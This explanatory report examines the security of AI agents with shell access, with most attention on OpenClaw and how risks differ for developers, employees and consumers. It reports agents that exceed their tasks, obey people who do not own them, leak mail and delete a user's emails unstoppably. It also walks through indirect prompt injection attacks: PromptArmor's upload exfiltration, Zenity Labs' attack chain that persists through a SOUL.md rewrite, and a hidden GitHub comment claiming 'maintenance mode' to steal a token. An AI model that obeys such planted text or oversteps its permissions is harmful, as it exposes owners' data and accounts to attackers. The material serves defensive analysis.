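# Security of AI agents with shell access: how the risks differ between developers and the general public

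## What is an agent with shell access, and who uses one?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. An agent has shell access if its actions include running operating-system commands, the typed instructions programmers use to list files, install software and start other programs. These commands have the permissions of the account the agent runs under. On a home computer that is usually the owner's account, so the agent can read, change or delete more or less anything the owner can.

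Programmers were the first to use these agents in large numbers, starting in 2025, mostly through Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In 2026 both companies, and then Meta and Google, began offering closely related software to the general public as personal assistants. Many of the new users have never opened a terminal, the window for typing commands. Some products give the model a full command line, while others let it click through apps or act in online accounts, and buyers cannot easily tell which from the name.

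### From a request to a command

Suppose someone types "tidy my downloads folder". The program around the model, which developers call a harness, sends the model that sentence and a list of tools, each with a name and a short description. The model can only produce text, so it cannot touch a file itself. When the task calls for an action, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed form that names one tool and the input for it. Here the tool would be the shell, and the input would be a command that lists everything in the folder. The harness recognises the tool call, passes the command to the operating system, and adds the output to the conversation. The output might list some old installers, a bank statement, a few dozen photos, and a PDF that a stranger attached to an email.

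The model then receives the whole conversation again, now with the file list at the end, and produces another tool call. That call might create a folder for invoices, and the next might move files into it. If a file's name doesn't make its contents clear, the model may call a tool to read the file, and the text is also added to the conversation. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call.

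In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described asking Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which of his recent blog drafts were unpublished and nearly ready. The agent ran a command that found 46 recently changed text files, made 44 web searches to check what he had already published, and ranked the remaining drafts. The tool call on his screen contained the command and a one-line description in plain English, which is the only part most non-programmers could read. One of the drafts it recommended had already appeared elsewhere. The mistake did no harm because the task involved only reading. Tidying a folder moves files and may delete some, so a similar mistake there would leave files wrongly moved or deleted.

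Several controls can sit between the tool call and the operating system. A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. An action classifier is a separate model that checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it. A sandbox limits the files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach, whatever the model proposes.

OpenAI's *Permission modes* describes three settings that combine these in the ChatGPT desktop app. By default, the agent can read and edit files in one workspace, and it asks the user before it goes online or leaves that workspace. With automatic review on, ChatGPT reviews those requests instead of the user, and OpenAI warns that the review can make mistakes. With full access, the agent can edit any file on the computer and run networked commands without approval. A setting that lets an agent act without permission prompts is called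 a bypass mode. Experts use bypass modes too. Willison admits that he habitually runs Claude Code in one.

Bypass modes matter so much because ordinary computers grant a program access based mostly on the account it runs in, rather than the task it performs. An agent tidying one folder needs access only to that folder, but if it runs in the owner's account, it can usually also reach the owner's tax returns, photo library and saved browser logins. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for access that a program has simply because of where it runs.

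Users can extend an agent with add-ons. A skill is an installable folder of instructions and scripts. A skill for invoices, for example, might contain instructions for naming them and a script that extracts the amounts. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), skills have been an open standard since December 2025, so a skill written for one agent can work in another. An MCP server is a program that links an agent to tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It might let the agent search a mailbox, for example. Consumer products usually call such links connectors or plugins.

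### The lethal trifecta

Everything the model receives, including its user's request and a stranger's PDF, arrives as text in one conversation. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

How bad the result can be depends on what else the agent can access. Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Whoever wrote the untrusted content may then be able to make the agent send them the private data, which security engineers call exfiltration. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

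An ordinary request can bring all three parts together. An agent tidying a downloads folder has access to private papers and files from strangers, which are two of the parts. The third, a network connection, usually comes with the shell, since many everyday commands can open one.

The outbound route is hard to close. By default, Anthropic's Cowork could contact only a fixed list of internet domains. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reported in *2 posts tagged “claude-cowork”* that the security firm PromptArmor had found a way around this restriction. The list included Anthropic's own service, which accepts file uploads from any customer, including an attacker with an account. Hidden instructions could therefore make the agent upload the user's files to an address that the filter allowed. PromptArmor's demonstration proves that the route existed, but does not measure how often criminals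 use such routes.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker can make an agent delete a folder without the agent sending data anywhere, as long as the agent reads untrusted content and has permission to delete the folder.

### Where the agent runs

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people message through chat apps such as Signal or Telegram. Like Claude Code, it usually runs directly on the user's machine. Unless the user has set up a sandbox, the agent's commands act on real files with all the permissions of the user's account. This is much of the attraction for programmers, because the agent works with the same project folders and tools as they do.

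Cowork places a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk, between the agent and the user's computer. Willison first suspected a container because of an odd file path in the first command. He then had Claude Code reverse-engineer the app and found that it starts a custom Linux system through Apple's virtualization framework. *Linux Container Environment Report* (simonw, 2026), a technical report on his GitHub account, identifies the system as Ubuntu 22.04. Anthropic says the agent can reach only the folders the user gives it access to.

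Users don't need to know about this arrangement, which Willison considers an advantage. Duke University's *What Claude Cowork Actually Does and What It Doesn't* (2026) recounts how its writer came to understand the virtual machine through a crash, while working out how to recover data. Cowork can still change files on the user's computer, as Nolan (2026) reported at the launch in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, so a mistake inside a granted folder affects the user's real files.

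A cloud virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs in the vendor's data centre. Anthropic's Duet, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse all use one. Meta (2026) says that each Muse user has a dedicated machine that stores their data and their credentials for connected services, and that a separate "Sentinel" agent must approve anything sent to the internet. The agent can work while the user's laptop is off and, at least at first, cannot access the laptop's disk.

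A virtual machine cannot isolate an agent from an account that the user has deliberately connected. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* points out that Duet needs access to apps such as email and calendar to have any context for its work. A mailbox contains private data, receives messages from strangers and can send mail. If the agent may use all of it freely, the mailbox alone provides the whole trifecta, whatever machine the agent runs on.

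Products also don't stay in one category, so what an agent can damage depends on how a particular person has set it up. According to Anthropic's release notes, Cowork became able to operate the user's real desktop in March 2026, outside the virtual machine that contained its commands, and in July it began to run sessions in the cloud as well. Muse started in the cloud, and nine days later Meta released a Mac app that can reach local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar with the user's permission. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) covers that app and a flaw in it that Meta quickly fixed. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, uses local files on the desktop. On paid plans it also uses a browser on a remote machine, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Grok Bot, from xAI, has its own cloud computer but can also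 run commands on the user's computer if the user enables this and approves it under a local policy, according to xAI's *Work with Grok Bot*.

### From programmers' tools to consumer products

OpenAI tried the consumer market early. Its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) announced an agent with its own computer that could browse, run code and prepare slides. Most of the products that followed developed from tools for programmers.

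The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025, at first under the name Warelay. It spread quickly among enthusiasts. One of its maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line to use.

By contrast, Anthropic aimed Cowork, released on January 12, 2026, at people who are not developers. Willison had long called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, and said it lacked only an interface without a terminal and a less intimidating name. Cowork had both, and he judged the underlying software to be largely unchanged. Anthropic offered it first to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, extended it to the $20 plan four days later, and released it generally on Mac and Windows on April 9. On September 16 Anthropic began building Cowork into every Claude conversation, so that users no longer choose a mode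 before handing over a bigger task and see little distinction on screen between chatting and running an agent.

OpenAI made a similar move on July 9, when it built Codex technology into ChatGPT Work. It offers the desktop version on every plan, including the free one (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026).

Muse followed on September 8. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent "built for everyone". Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) called it one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, and said OpenClaw was popular with programmers but not yet widely used. OpenAI presented Dots on September 29. Anthropic opened a preview of Duet on October 21, with a waiting list and only in the United States. In November, Google began letting paying adults in the United States have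 its Gemini app for Mac operate their computers. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* lists tidying folders as one use and reports that Gemini makes temporary backups of the files it handles.

These agents can act through a shell, app control, or connected accounts, and the risks differ. A shell lets the model do a great deal with one line, often with nothing visible on the screen. App control lets the agent click and type in ordinary programs. It is slower, but it works inside sessions where the user is already signed in, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks as the account holder's own. The agent also sees whatever is on the screen, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* says can include private documents in Claude's version. Connected accounts don't put local files at risk by themselves, but they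 do put at risk what the account holds and what it can send.

An agent that can control apps can gain shell access if one of those apps is a terminal. OpenAI blocks its agent from automating terminal apps because this could bypass the security rules that govern commands. TechRadar does not mention whether Google has a similar rule.

It is harder to tell whether the cloud agents have a shell. Vellum's *Official Muse breakdown*, a software vendor's blog post and so a weak source, describes a Linux system on which Muse can compile code and run scheduled jobs. Columbus gives some indirect support, reporting that Muse can write its own connectors to services that offer command-line tools and that it built a working deal-tracking app from a tester's plain-language prompts alone. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes Dots as having a cloud computer with a browser and plugins for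 over 4,000 apps, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists debugging computer systems among its tasks. The Indian Express reports that Duet has its own browser, connects to more than 6,000 apps and can build web apps. Dots and Duet probably run commands inside their cloud machines, but that is an inference from what they can do.

| Product | Shell | App control | Connected accounts |
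|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes, on the user's machine | Since March 2026 | Through MCP servers |
| OpenClaw | Yes, on the user's machine | Browser | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | Yes, in a local or cloud virtual machine | Since March 2026, on the real desktop | Yes |
| ChatGPT Work (desktop) | Yes, in a sandbox by default | Yes | Yes |
| Muse | In the cloud machine, according to Vellum | Cloud browser; the Mac app adds local files and some Apple apps | Yes |
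| Dots | Probable, in the cloud machine | Cloud browser; the user's device if connected | Yes |
| Claude Duet | Probable, in the cloud machine | Cloud browser | Yes |
| Gemini for Mac | Unclear | Yes, on the user's machine | Web access through the Mac |

### How many people use them

On GitHub, the site where programmers share code, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 copies on March 2, 2026. A star is a bookmark, and many people who star a project never install it.

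OpenAI's figures are closer to actual use. In July 2026, the company said that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, and that more than 1 million used it for work outside software development. If both numbers cover the same period, about one in five users did non-programming work with a tool made for programmers, before that autumn's consumer launches. OpenAI counted these users itself and published the figures in a product announcement.

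Sensor Tower, a market-research firm independent of Meta, estimated that Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, as Columbus reports, and about 2.8 million in its first two weeks, according to the Indian Express. These figures do not show how many people connected a mailbox or kept the app. Still, Muse reached an audience in two weeks of the same order of magnitude as Codex's weekly audience, and it reached members of the public who have no particular reason to know what a shell is.

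### Developers, employees and consumers

In this report, developers are programmers who configure their own agent. They choose its permission settings and add-ons, and can generally understand the commands it runs, though they may not read them.

Employees work on machines that their employer manages, so the employer can set limits for them. For example, before Claude can send email from a company's Microsoft 365 accounts, an administrator has to consent to the extra permissions and switch the feature on, according to Anthropic's release notes. OpenAI offers workplaces shared agents that run in the cloud within permissions the organisation sets. Employers can also refuse to allow an agent. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted state enterprises and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers.

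Consumers are private users with no administrator. They rely on the vendor's defaults and their own judgment, and their agents may have access to much of a household's affairs. On November 5, 2026, Anthropic announced a security centre and central management for its Enterprise plans. The same day, it introduced a beta that lets individual US subscribers link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude.

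The groups describe situations, and one person can be in several of them in a day. A developer who runs a carefully sandboxed agent at work is a consumer at home, perhaps with Muse on the family Mac. Employees can also bring consumer agents into the workplace. Columbus warns that an employee can install Muse without asking anyone and connect the company mailbox to it, and that the security team then has little central view of what Muse can reach. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* tells readers to get permission before they try computer-control features on an employer's computer, and says the answer will probably be no.

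Duet may add to this mixing. Anthropic designed it for professionals and small-business owners, but Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* reports that the company does not yet offer it on its Team and Enterprise plans. An office worker who wants it now has to subscribe privately and decide whether to connect their work calendar.

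## What changes in the threat model when the users are the general public?

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, which routes the attackers could take, and which parts of the system the defender trusts. Most of this also depends on who is using the software. If a programmer and a retired teacher run the same agent on the same model of laptop, a criminal who takes control of both could reach a company's servers from the programmer's laptop and a family's savings from the teacher's.

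The table compares the three groups on seven points. Twelve of the twenty-one cells are in italics because they are based on reasoning about how people in that group usually work. The other nine are based on a documented incident, a test or a product's documentation.

| | Developers | Employees | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Source code, production credentials, the right to publish packages | Company mail, documents and internal services | Private messages, mail, photos, linked bank accounts |
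| Likely attackers | Thieves who want credentials that reach other people's software | *Fraudsters and spies, or whoever controls a colleague's account* | *Fraudsters working in bulk, sometimes a partner or housemate* |
| Typical untrusted input | Code repositories, packages, web pages | *Outside mail, shared documents, colleagues' requests* | Mail, attachments, web pages, group chats |
| Configuration | The user's own choices, sometimes including bypass mode | The employer's limits, except on agents it doesn't know about | *The vendor's defaults* |
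| Skill in reading commands | *Usually good, though attention varies* | *Mixed* | *Usually little or none* |
| Monitoring | *The developer's own attention and logs* | A security team, with gaps | *The vendor, if anyone* |
| Recovery | *Good for code, poor for releases that others have installed* | *Company backups and support staff* | *Whatever backups and customer service exist* |

The evidence is strongest on assets. An agent like OpenClaw needs keys for AI services, logins for the user's accounts and access to local files, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Some owners accidentally leave the agent's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, warned that a visitor to such a page could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages, and could impersonate the owner to their contacts (Krebs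 on Security, 2026). Those owners had managed to set up OpenClaw, so they were probably more technical than the average Muse customer, but a consumer agent with a connected mailbox holds many of the same assets.

Most of the untrusted input is also easy to document. OpenClaw lists web pages, emails, attachments and pasted text, and warns that they are a risk even if only the owner can message the agent. The likely attackers are harder to identify. Bulk fraud seems the most plausible threat to consumers, since few households would be worth the effort of a tailored attack. This is a guess about criminals' incentives.

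Configuration is difficult even for skilled users. OpenClaw's access rules apply at four levels (the whole installation, an agent, a session and a tool), and rules at one level can override those at another. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) warns that users may weaken their protections by mistake, and that an audit can miss this because the rule is valid but isn't what the user meant. Bitsight, a security company, found 679 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet on January 27, 2026, and 31,674 on February 8, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. These figures don't measure break-ins or separate novices from programmers, and they rose while OpenClaw was becoming popular.

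The case that users' lack of technical ability adds risk rests mainly on argument. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a personal blog post, plausibly argues that people who can follow the installation steps often can't judge what access they have just granted. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, argue that non-technical users are more likely to lose data or money through their own errors. Their guide offers plain-language steps and a skill, a type of add-on, that applies safer settings automatically. The skill spares beginners some difficult work, but they must install it first, and malicious add-ons are one of the seven risks the guide describes.

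Even experts can't always stop an agent in time. TechTarget reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, watched OpenClaw delete hundreds of her emails and couldn't stop it from her phone.

At work, OpenClaw poses the same monitoring problem as Muse. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* notes that individuals can set it up without IT oversight. When an employee does this, the employer's data has roughly the same protections as a consumer's. Even approved agents may escape notice. Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* predicts that organisations will miss suspicious behaviour until something breaks, because they trust the agent as an insider. Unit 42 sells security services and gives no measured detection rate.

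### Many small losses or one large one

A simple formula shows how these differences combine:

Expected loss per year = N × a × s × (d + w)

N is the number of agents, a is the number of attacks that reach each agent in a year, and s is the share of those attacks that succeed. d is the direct loss from one compromise, and w is the loss that the compromise passes on to other people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000,000 consumers each run an agent, an attack reaches one agent in ten each year, and one attack in a thousand succeeds. That gives 5,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 500 compromises a year. If each costs its victim $400 and nobody else loses anything, the total annual loss is $200,000.

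Suppose 500 developers each face two attacks a year, with the same success rate. That gives 500 × 2 × 0.001, or one compromise a year. It costs the developer's company $50,000 and the 10,000 people who install the developer's software $20 each, for a total of $250,000.

The two totals are close, but the problems are very different. In the first, 500 people lose $400 each, and many may never report it. In the second, one break-in causes all the damage, mostly to people who have never met the developer and may not know that an agent was involved.

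The ranking also depends on what the losses are divided by. Per agent, the expected loss is 4 cents for consumers and $500 for developers. The developer's side bears $100 of that $500, and people downstream bear the other $400. A developer deciding whether to buy better protection might rationally count only the $100, which would be bad for everyone else.

Losses also vary more from year to year for the developers than for the consumers. If attacks succeed independently of each other, the number of consumer compromises will usually fall between about 455 and 545, so the yearly loss is fairly predictable. The developers have about a 37% chance of no compromise at all in a given year. They could go several years without an incident, conclude that their precautions work, and then lose $250,000 in a single incident.

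Download and weekly user counts give a rough estimate of N in the formula, but the other terms are much harder to estimate. Laboratory tests of prompt injection estimate s for the attacks that researchers chose, which may differ from the attacks that reach ordinary users. A dollar figure also leaves out part of the harm when a stranger reads someone's private messages.

### When everyone has the same settings

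The example assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. That is a poor assumption for consumers, because most of them probably keep the vendor's default settings, so a flaw in those settings exposes nearly every customer at once.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary attacks on the 5,000,000 consumers never succeed, but that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that attackers find a flaw in a default setting and use it against every agent. The expected number of compromises is still 500, and the expected loss is still $200,000. But in nearly every year nobody loses anything, and in a year when the attack happens the loss is $2 billion. A company that looked only at the average would treat this risk the same as 500 scattered thefts, although no customer-service department could handle five million victims at once.

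OpenClaw has already had shared flaws of this kind. Attackers could exploit one, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-25253, by getting a user to click a malicious link. Zheng and colleagues explain that the click sent the attacker a token, a secret value that gave control of the user's agent. The attacker could then run code on the user's computer without the user approving anything.

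The other involved OpenClaw's trust in connections from the same computer. Some owners put a reverse proxy, a program that forwards internet traffic, in front of the agent, and if they misconfigured it, every visitor appeared to be local. O'Reilly checked a few dozen installations by hand and found eight completely open, according to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a chronology in a Russian security magazine. OpenClaw's documentation now describes authentication as on by default, and the software no longer treats connections forwarded by a proxy the owner hasn't listed as local.

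Both flaws were in code that many people shared, but neither compromised everyone automatically. Exploiting the first required a click, and exploiting the second required a badly configured proxy. In the formula, a shared flaw raises s for all users at once. The less each victim has to do for the attack to work, the more s rises, and the worst flaws would require no action from the victim.

Developers also share components, and Unit 42 warns that a single corrupted model or connector can spread hostile behaviour across many teams. But developers' settings vary more than consumers' do, so one developer may have a sandbox that contains an attack while another has none. This variety gives developers as a group some unplanned protection.

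Shared settings also make repairs faster, because a vendor that runs agents in its own cloud can correct a bad default for every customer at once. With self-hosted software such as OpenClaw, each owner has to install the update, and the owners least able to judge a security notice may take the longest.

### Are consumers always at greater risk?

Consumers probably have less skill, less monitoring and less help with recovery than developers, but they are not always worse off. The risk also depends on the value of what an attacker can reach, which is often higher for developers.

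A theft from one developer can affect many other people, as the Axios incident of early 2026 shows. An attacker stole a maintainer's publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used software package, and released a malicious version that could install a remote-control program on Windows, Mac and Linux machines. Zheng and colleagues report that it affected computers running OpenClaw. They don't attribute the theft to an agent, so the case isn't evidence of how often agents leak credentials. But it shows that w can be large when the victim writes software that other people, including consumers, install.

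*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses three scenarios to examine how an agent could cause losses like this. Goel, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the agent is well-meaning but makes mistakes, that attackers can influence only what it reads, and that the computers around it work as designed. The paper represents an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment they run in, and P the authority available to the agent. The danger comes from any part of P that the task doesn't need, including ambient authority.

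1. **A coding agent with a shell.** The agent needs the shell to search code and run tests. Its environment also contains passwords and keys, which every command inherits. An attacker puts instructions in a project's documentation, the agent runs the suggested commands, and one of them sends the keys to the attacker.
2. **An agent that can start a deployment pipeline.** A pipeline is an automated system that tests code and installs it on live servers. The agent may run in a sandbox, but the pipeline has production credentials. By following malicious comments in a proposed code change, the agent can start a deployment that nobody properly approved and leave a way in for the attacker.
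3. **A company-wide agent.** The agent uses company credentials to help many employees, and it can open code and services that some of them cannot. An employee can get at restricted material simply by asking for it. An attacker who takes over one employee's account can do the same.

None of these scenarios requires a software bug. In the second, the agent's sandbox gives less protection than it appears to, because the agent can have a more powerful system act for it.

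Goel tested related risks on a small agent built with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each of four artificial tasks ten times without a defence and ten times with a simple one. Without defences, the agent exceeded its task in 40% of runs when it had a shell it didn't need. It did so in every run when credentials were available in its environment, and also when a pipeline script could send them out. Removing the unneeded tool, clearing the credentials and checking the scripts each reduced unsafe runs to zero. Filtering out injected instructions helped less.

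These results show that the risks are real in this set-up and that simple precautions can help a lot. As Goel acknowledges, the samples are too small to show how often such failures happen in practice. Even a result of zero failures in ten runs calls for caution, because an agent that misbehaves a quarter of the time would still have about a one in eighteen chance of ten clean runs.

None of the three scenarios involves a household, but the first carries over easily. A consumer's saved browser logins correspond to the keys, and an emailed PDF to the project documentation. The second has a looser equivalent. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read the mailbox may be able to open accounts that its owner never connected to it. This is an inference from how the accounts work, which Goel did not test.

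Consumers may well be easier to compromise, but compromising a developer can do more damage. Neither the incidents nor Goel's experiment compares how often attacks succeed against the two groups. The claim that consumers are "always at greater risk" therefore goes further than this evidence, and it could lead a software company to underprotect its developers, whose credentials can give an attacker a way to reach all of its users.

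### One trust boundary per gateway

A single user rarely has to think about whose instructions the agent should follow, but the question comes up in Goel's third scenario. OpenClaw has a clear rule for this, but it doesn't suit every home or office.

Messages to OpenClaw pass through a gateway, a program that connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says each gateway should serve one trust boundary, meaning one person or a group whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its power to use its tools. OpenClaw doesn't support sharing a gateway among people who might attack one another, and says such people should run separate gateways, preferably under separate accounts or on separate machines.

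By default, commands run on the host computer without permission prompts, which OpenClaw calls an intentional choice for a trusted single operator. An unsandboxed agent with tools can also, by default, read every conversation on its gateway, including other people's. A sandboxed agent can see much less, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcripts. This is convenient for one person with several agents, but when several people share a gateway, a conversation that looks private on the screen may be open to somebody else's agent.

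**Family members** who trust each other may still not want to share every message, and a teenager shouldn't necessarily be able to use a parent's bank login. OpenClaw's guide to running several agents explains that private chats with one agent feed into the same main session, so real isolation requires a separate agent for each person. Separate agents on one gateway still have the gateway-wide visibility described above unless the owner restricts it.

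*Multi-Agent Architecture* describes how one careful owner set up a household installation with ten agents on one gateway. The main agent has full access and takes the owner's messages, while the agents for relatives and group chats have restricted tools and a list of permitted commands. This division is sensible but takes a lot of work, and few families include someone who could build and maintain it.

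In **group chats**, an owner can list the people allowed to give the agent commands, which stops a stranger in the group from simply asking for a file. By default, though, the model still reads text from people who are not on the list, through quoted messages and chat history. OpenClaw has a setting that filters this text out. The project treats reports of the default behaviour as suggestions for tighter settings, unless somebody shows that the text gets past another control.

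**Shared office agents** can fit the model if the whole team is within one trust boundary. OpenClaw recommends running them on a dedicated machine with work-only accounts and no personal logins. A company's Slack often includes a wider group, which can include temporary staff and people with no right to see payroll. Any of them could use whatever rights the agent has. The gateway labels each message with the conversation it belongs to, but OpenClaw warns that this label only directs messages and does not grant or deny permission.

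In a laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and connected them to email and Discord, a group-chat service. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents obeyed most requests from people who didn't own them, as long as they didn't look openly harmful. One outsider invented an urgent problem and obtained a list of 124 emails, with senders and subject lines, and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with him.

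In another test, the researchers planted private details in a mailbox. The agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when someone asked for it directly, but then supplied the whole email containing that number and a bank account number. It had apparently learned to recognise suspicious questions, but not to determine who was entitled to the information.

The researchers gave these agents unrestricted shells and encouraged people to attack them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen in ordinary homes or offices. They also used OpenClaw in a way that its trust model doesn't support. Consumers could do the same without realizing it, because nothing in a group chat shows that adding a friend also shares control of a computer.

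OpenClaw is working on better separation between users. Its *Multi-tenant hosting* describes a tool, labelled experimental, that gives each person or organisation a complete gateway in its own container, with separate credentials and files. But version 2.0 lets several users share cloud sessions, and its new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Register.

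### Thirty-nine threats, eleven of them critical

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a broader analysis of OpenClaw in February 2026, *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026). Huang examined the code using MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI agent into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to add-ons and other agents at the top. Huang identified 39 threats and rated 11 critical, 12 high, 13 medium and 3 low.

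Only two of the eleven critical threats are mainly about hidden or manipulative instructions, and two more are about malicious add-ons. The other seven concern stored credentials, file permissions and settings that let too many people in or give commands too much power. Examples include passwords saved without encryption, a gateway open to the network, and a message policy that accepts strangers. These are old security problems, and they depend heavily on who configures the machine. A folder that other accounts can read poses little risk on a laptop with one user but much more on a shared family computer.

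Huang also found that OpenClaw had no way to detect unusual behaviour while an agent was running, and no regular adversarial safety testing. Huang describes how an attacker could combine several weaknesses by taking over the gateway, accessing the stored conversations, altering them to influence the model, and then using the agent to control others, but does not report carrying out this attack. The severity ratings are also expert judgments, so they can help decide what to fix first but can't provide a value for s in the loss formula.

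Huang's analysis also describes some protections differently from OpenClaw's own documentation. Huang lists an encrypted conversation store, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, any program or user with access to the files can read the transcripts. Huang describes separate sessions as the default, whereas the documentation lists one shared session as the general default and notes that the command-line set-up switches on separation. The software may have changed between the two documents, but the difference matters to a family that assumes its members' chats are separate.

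A later audit seems much more reassuring. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises OpenClaw's own announcement, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and that OpenClaw has fixed all those that needed action. One recurring fault was that permissions did not carry through correctly when an agent handled a request in several steps.

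Huang's eleven critical threats and the audit's finding of no critical vulnerabilities can both be accurate, because Huang listed things that could go wrong, including through an owner's bad settings, while the audit confirmed faults in the software. OpenClaw also defines a vulnerability narrowly. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent send out someone's tax return without bypassing any access rule or sandbox, OpenClaw would normally close a report of it without action. A developer who has read the trust model might accept that risk in exchange for a powerful tool, but a consumer is unlikely to know that OpenClaw excludes such cases.

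## How does outside text take control of an agent?

Indirect prompt injection works because the model receives the owner's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). As Nakibly and Babo explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), the model cannot reliably tell which tokens are instructions and which are only material to work on.

Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. If someone types a database command into the name field of an online form, a properly written program passes it to the database as a name, and the database stores it without running it. The separation is built into the program, so the wording of the input can't override it.

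A language model does not separate instructions from data. The harness labels each passage with its origin, such as the user or a tool, and vendors train models to give the user's words priority. But the labels are also input to the same model, and training makes the model less likely to obey a sentence in an email but doesn't guarantee that it won't. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

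Telling the model to ignore all instructions in outside text wouldn't work, because many ordinary tasks require following some of them. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and attackers try to write instructions that seem to serve it.

### From a document to a lasting foothold

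Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, a demonstration from February 2026, covers every stage of such an attack. The imagined victim is an employee who runs OpenClaw on a work computer with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gives it instructions through Slack, and has connected it to the company's Google account.

The attacker first has to put the text somewhere the agent will read it. They can do this without access to the victim's computer, by sending an email, sharing a document or posting on a website. The researchers used a document that opened with ordinary business text and had their instructions further down. They did not publish the wording of those instructions.

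Text in a document can affect an agent only once the agent reads it as part of a task from its owner. The owner doesn't have to click on anything or even see the document.

The agent already has a plan at this point, so the planted text has to change that plan. Attackers often disguise their instruction as routine work. For example, they may put it last on an otherwise normal checklist or invent a record showing that someone has already approved it. In Zenity's demonstration, the agent came to treat adding a new chat connection as part of its job.

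The agent then issues a command based on the changed plan, and the harness runs it unless a control stops it. Here the agent connected itself to a Telegram account the researchers controlled, and from then on it followed their instructions as it did its owner's. They had it find files on the computer, send the contents to an outside address and delete the originals.

Finally, the researchers took steps to keep their access. OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's character and limits in a file called SOUL.md, and the harness gives it to the model in every conversation. The researchers had the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that changed this file every two minutes, so that the agent kept fetching new instructions from an address they controlled. Removing the Telegram connection would not have removed the scheduled task. They also had the agent install a conventional remote-control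 program, which let them control the computer without the agent.

Every step used an intended OpenClaw feature, so Zenity Labs did not need to exploit a software flaw. The demonstration shows the attack was possible with OpenClaw's default settings in early 2026, but not how often it succeeds.

The victim was an employee, but the method doesn't depend on that, and a shared document could reach a consumer's agent in the same way. The consumer would probably find it harder to recover. A company can have its IT staff wipe the machine, but a consumer who deletes an unfamiliar chat connection might reasonably think the problem is over.

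### What developers' agents read

Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, which is a public bug report or request. Many projects use agents to sort these issues, and some of these agents have a shell and a token that lets them change the project's code.

GitHub also lets people write hidden comments, which the site never displays but an agent usually receives. In July 2026, someone filed an apparently ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. In a hidden comment, they told the agent that looks for duplicate reports that it was in a special maintenance mode and instructed it to copy the project's access token to a place from which a later step might publish it. The comment used the correct name of the agent's shell tool, so its author had evidently studied how the project set up the agent.

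Nakibly and Babo found this comment in a search of 142.7 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes). They identified 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI agents. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. Twenty-four of the attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens.

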